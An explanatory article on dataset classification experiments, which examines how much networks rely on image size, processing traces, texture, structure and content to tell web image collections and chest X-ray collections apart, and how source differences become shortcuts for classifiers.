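| Long caption written by a model | 66.1% |
| Short caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Boxes labelled with object names | 61.9% |

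A Fourier transform separates the fine detail (high frequencies) from the coarse structure (low frequencies). Both scores are high, so the collections differ in both texture and broad shapes.

One network reached 80.1% accuracy on shuffled tiles, which lack layout, and another reached 73.2% on contours, which lack colour and surface texture. If each network recognised some images and guessed on the rest, the first recognised about 70% of the images and the second about 60%, so at least 30% were recognisable both from shuffled tiles and from contours alone.

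Combining two versions of the same image gives more direct evidence. In this experiment, contours alone scored 73.1%, and adding the labelled boxes did not change the score. Adding colour to the contours, in the form of randomly shuffled pixels, raised it only to 74.2%. Adding colour to the boxes raised their score more, from 61.5% to 68.9%, because the boxes contain much less information about shape than the contours do.

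Because the cues are redundant, a small loss of accuracy does not mean that the missing cue was uninformative. An autoencoder, which compresses an image (here to a sixteenth as many numbers) and then rebuilds it, may remove traces of compression and resizing. Accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 77.4% on the rebuilt images, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that such traces matter less than content. But a new network could also have made up for missing traces by learning other cues. Some traces of image size could also survive, because a blurred image may still be blurred after it is rebuilt.

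The contour drawings may reveal image size too. Zeng and colleagues resized the drawings after tracing the contours, so lines from a small image would come out thicker than lines from a large one. Captions are better evidence of a difference in content, because a caption such as "a bedroom with a desk and a chair" contains no information about file size. A caption may occasionally mention that a picture is blurry, but this could hardly account for an accuracy of 63.8%.

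The datasets also differ in content, in ways that fit where their images came from. YFCC, which comes from a website where people share their own photographs, has more outdoor scenes and people. DataComp has more products on white backgrounds, logos and other graphics. A simple classifier given only a list of the ImageNet objects in each image scored 52.0%.

### How much comes from image size

Liu and He used resized images, so their network had no direct access to the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that resizing leaves traces of that size in the pixels, and that these traces account for most of the accuracy. For example, enlarging a small image makes it blurry, while shrinking a large one does not.

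They trained three networks on 10,000 images from each of the same three collections, and the networks identified the source collection with 84% to 87% accuracy. They then tested the networks on meaningless computer-generated textures. When the textures were 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 pixels wide, a common size in CC, the networks assigned 49% to 57% of them to CC. Image size clearly affects the networks' answers when the images have no meaningful content, but this result does not show how much size matters in real photographs.

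In a second experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 pixels and enlarged it to 224, which should make the traces of resizing more alike but also removes real detail, such as small print. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. Liu and He had reduced images even further, to 64 × 64 pixels, and still reached 78.4%. At that resolution, a small original should look about as sharp as a large one. Liu and He trained on 100 times as many images as Saleknia and Sabokrou, so their network may have had a better chance to learn cues other than size.

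Networks trained only on what resizing removes did even better, at 88% to 89%. Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each image to 224 pixels, enlarged it to its original size, and subtracted the original. The difference is nearly blank for images that were already small, because they lose almost nothing, but it contains visible outlines for larger ones. The original size is therefore much easier to detect than in an ordinary resized image, and the difference also preserves some of the content.

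To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three groups without using the dataset labels. They used vectors from DINOv2, which they expected to depend less on resolution. Matching each group to the dataset it fitted best gave an accuracy of 46.95%. They call this close to chance, but it is more than 13 points above chance on tens of thousands of images.

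This method can also miss real differences in content. Suppose two collections each contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, but the animals wear collars in only one. Sorting the images into two groups would probably separate cats from dogs and score 50%, while a classifier trained on the labels could score 100% by using the collars. The 46.95% is therefore better read as a sign that the collections do not form three obvious groups than as a measure of how much their content differs.

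A linear classifier trained on the same vectors scored 66.9%, but some of that accuracy may come from traces of image size. When Saleknia and Sabokrou used a program to sharpen and enlarge DataComp images without changing their content, a linear classifier could tell the new versions from the originals 76.6% of the time.

Other processing also leaves traces. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) studied 47 networks that convert images into vectors. A linear classifier could often identify from these vectors how much JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing an image had undergone. The best accuracy was above 80% for each type of processing, and came from models trained with text. Even with 95% of each photograph covered, classifiers using some models' vectors correctly identified the camera's manufacturer, out of nine, more than 30% of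 the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

Image size and processing therefore probably account for part of the 84.7%, and the caption results show that content does too. Because the cues are redundant, it is hard to say how much each contributes.

### The same test on chest X-rays

Chest X-rays all show the same part of the body, so their content should vary less than that of web images. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to tell four large X-ray collections apart, three from the United States and one from Spain. They first converted all the images to the same size, file format and compression setting, and made sure that no patient had images in both the training and test sets. The table gives ResNet-50's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Guessing would score about 25%.

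| What remained of the X-ray | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Area around the lungs | 99.3% |
| Lungs and heart only | 99.0% |
| Area around the lungs, shuffled tiles | 97.8% |
| Contours of organs and bones | 88.6% |
| Map of organs and bones | 86.6% |
| Area around the lungs, shuffled pixels | 62.5% |

As with web images, shuffling the tiles made little difference, and contours alone were enough for a high score (88.6%). Dack and Dai conclude that brightness and texture cause the bias and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The shuffle results show that a classifier does not need structure to tell the collections apart, but the contour result means that structure also differs between them. The left lung, for example, fills 16.8% of the average image in the Spanish collection and 12.2% in one of the American ones. This difference could come from the patients or from how closely each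 hospital framed the chest.

Two of the collections originally used a lossless format, and converting them to JPEG cannot reproduce the earlier processing of the other two, so differences remain even when all the files share a format. But these fine traces are unlikely to explain the whole result, because ResNet-50 still scored 93.7% when the images were only 32 pixels wide.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports near-perfect classification of the same four sources with another convolutional network, DenseNet-161.

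### When the source becomes a shortcut

Whether a cue counts as a shortcut in dataset classification depends on the purpose of the test. If researchers want to know how the content of two collections differs, image size is a shortcut, but the share of outdoor scenes is a legitimate cue. If they only want to know whether a network could tell the collections apart, both cues are legitimate. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) uses the test for the second purpose, to help explain why adding breast scans from other collections made a clinical classifier worse.

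Differences between image sources become a problem for an ordinary classifier when the source also predicts the label. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) describes a collection of brain scans in which scans without tumours came from one source and scans with tumours came from others. A classifier that used only information from the file headers separated the two groups with a class-averaged accuracy of 95.9%. An image network does not receive the header, but differences in size or compression may be visible in the pixels.

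Real differences in content can cause the same problem. If all the dog pictures came from YFCC and all the cat pictures from DataComp, a network could learn to label outdoor scenes as dogs and white backgrounds as cats. Equalising the files would not remove that shortcut, but taking both animals from both collections in equal proportions would, because the source would no longer predict the label.

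Detectors of AI-generated images face a similar risk. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examines one collection in which every real image sampled had one set of JPEG compression values and every synthetic image had another, so a program could separate them from those values alone. The detectors did much worse on a second collection, of screenshots that had all been rescaled and compressed in the same way. The drop may have come from the new kind of image or from the loss of the compression cue.
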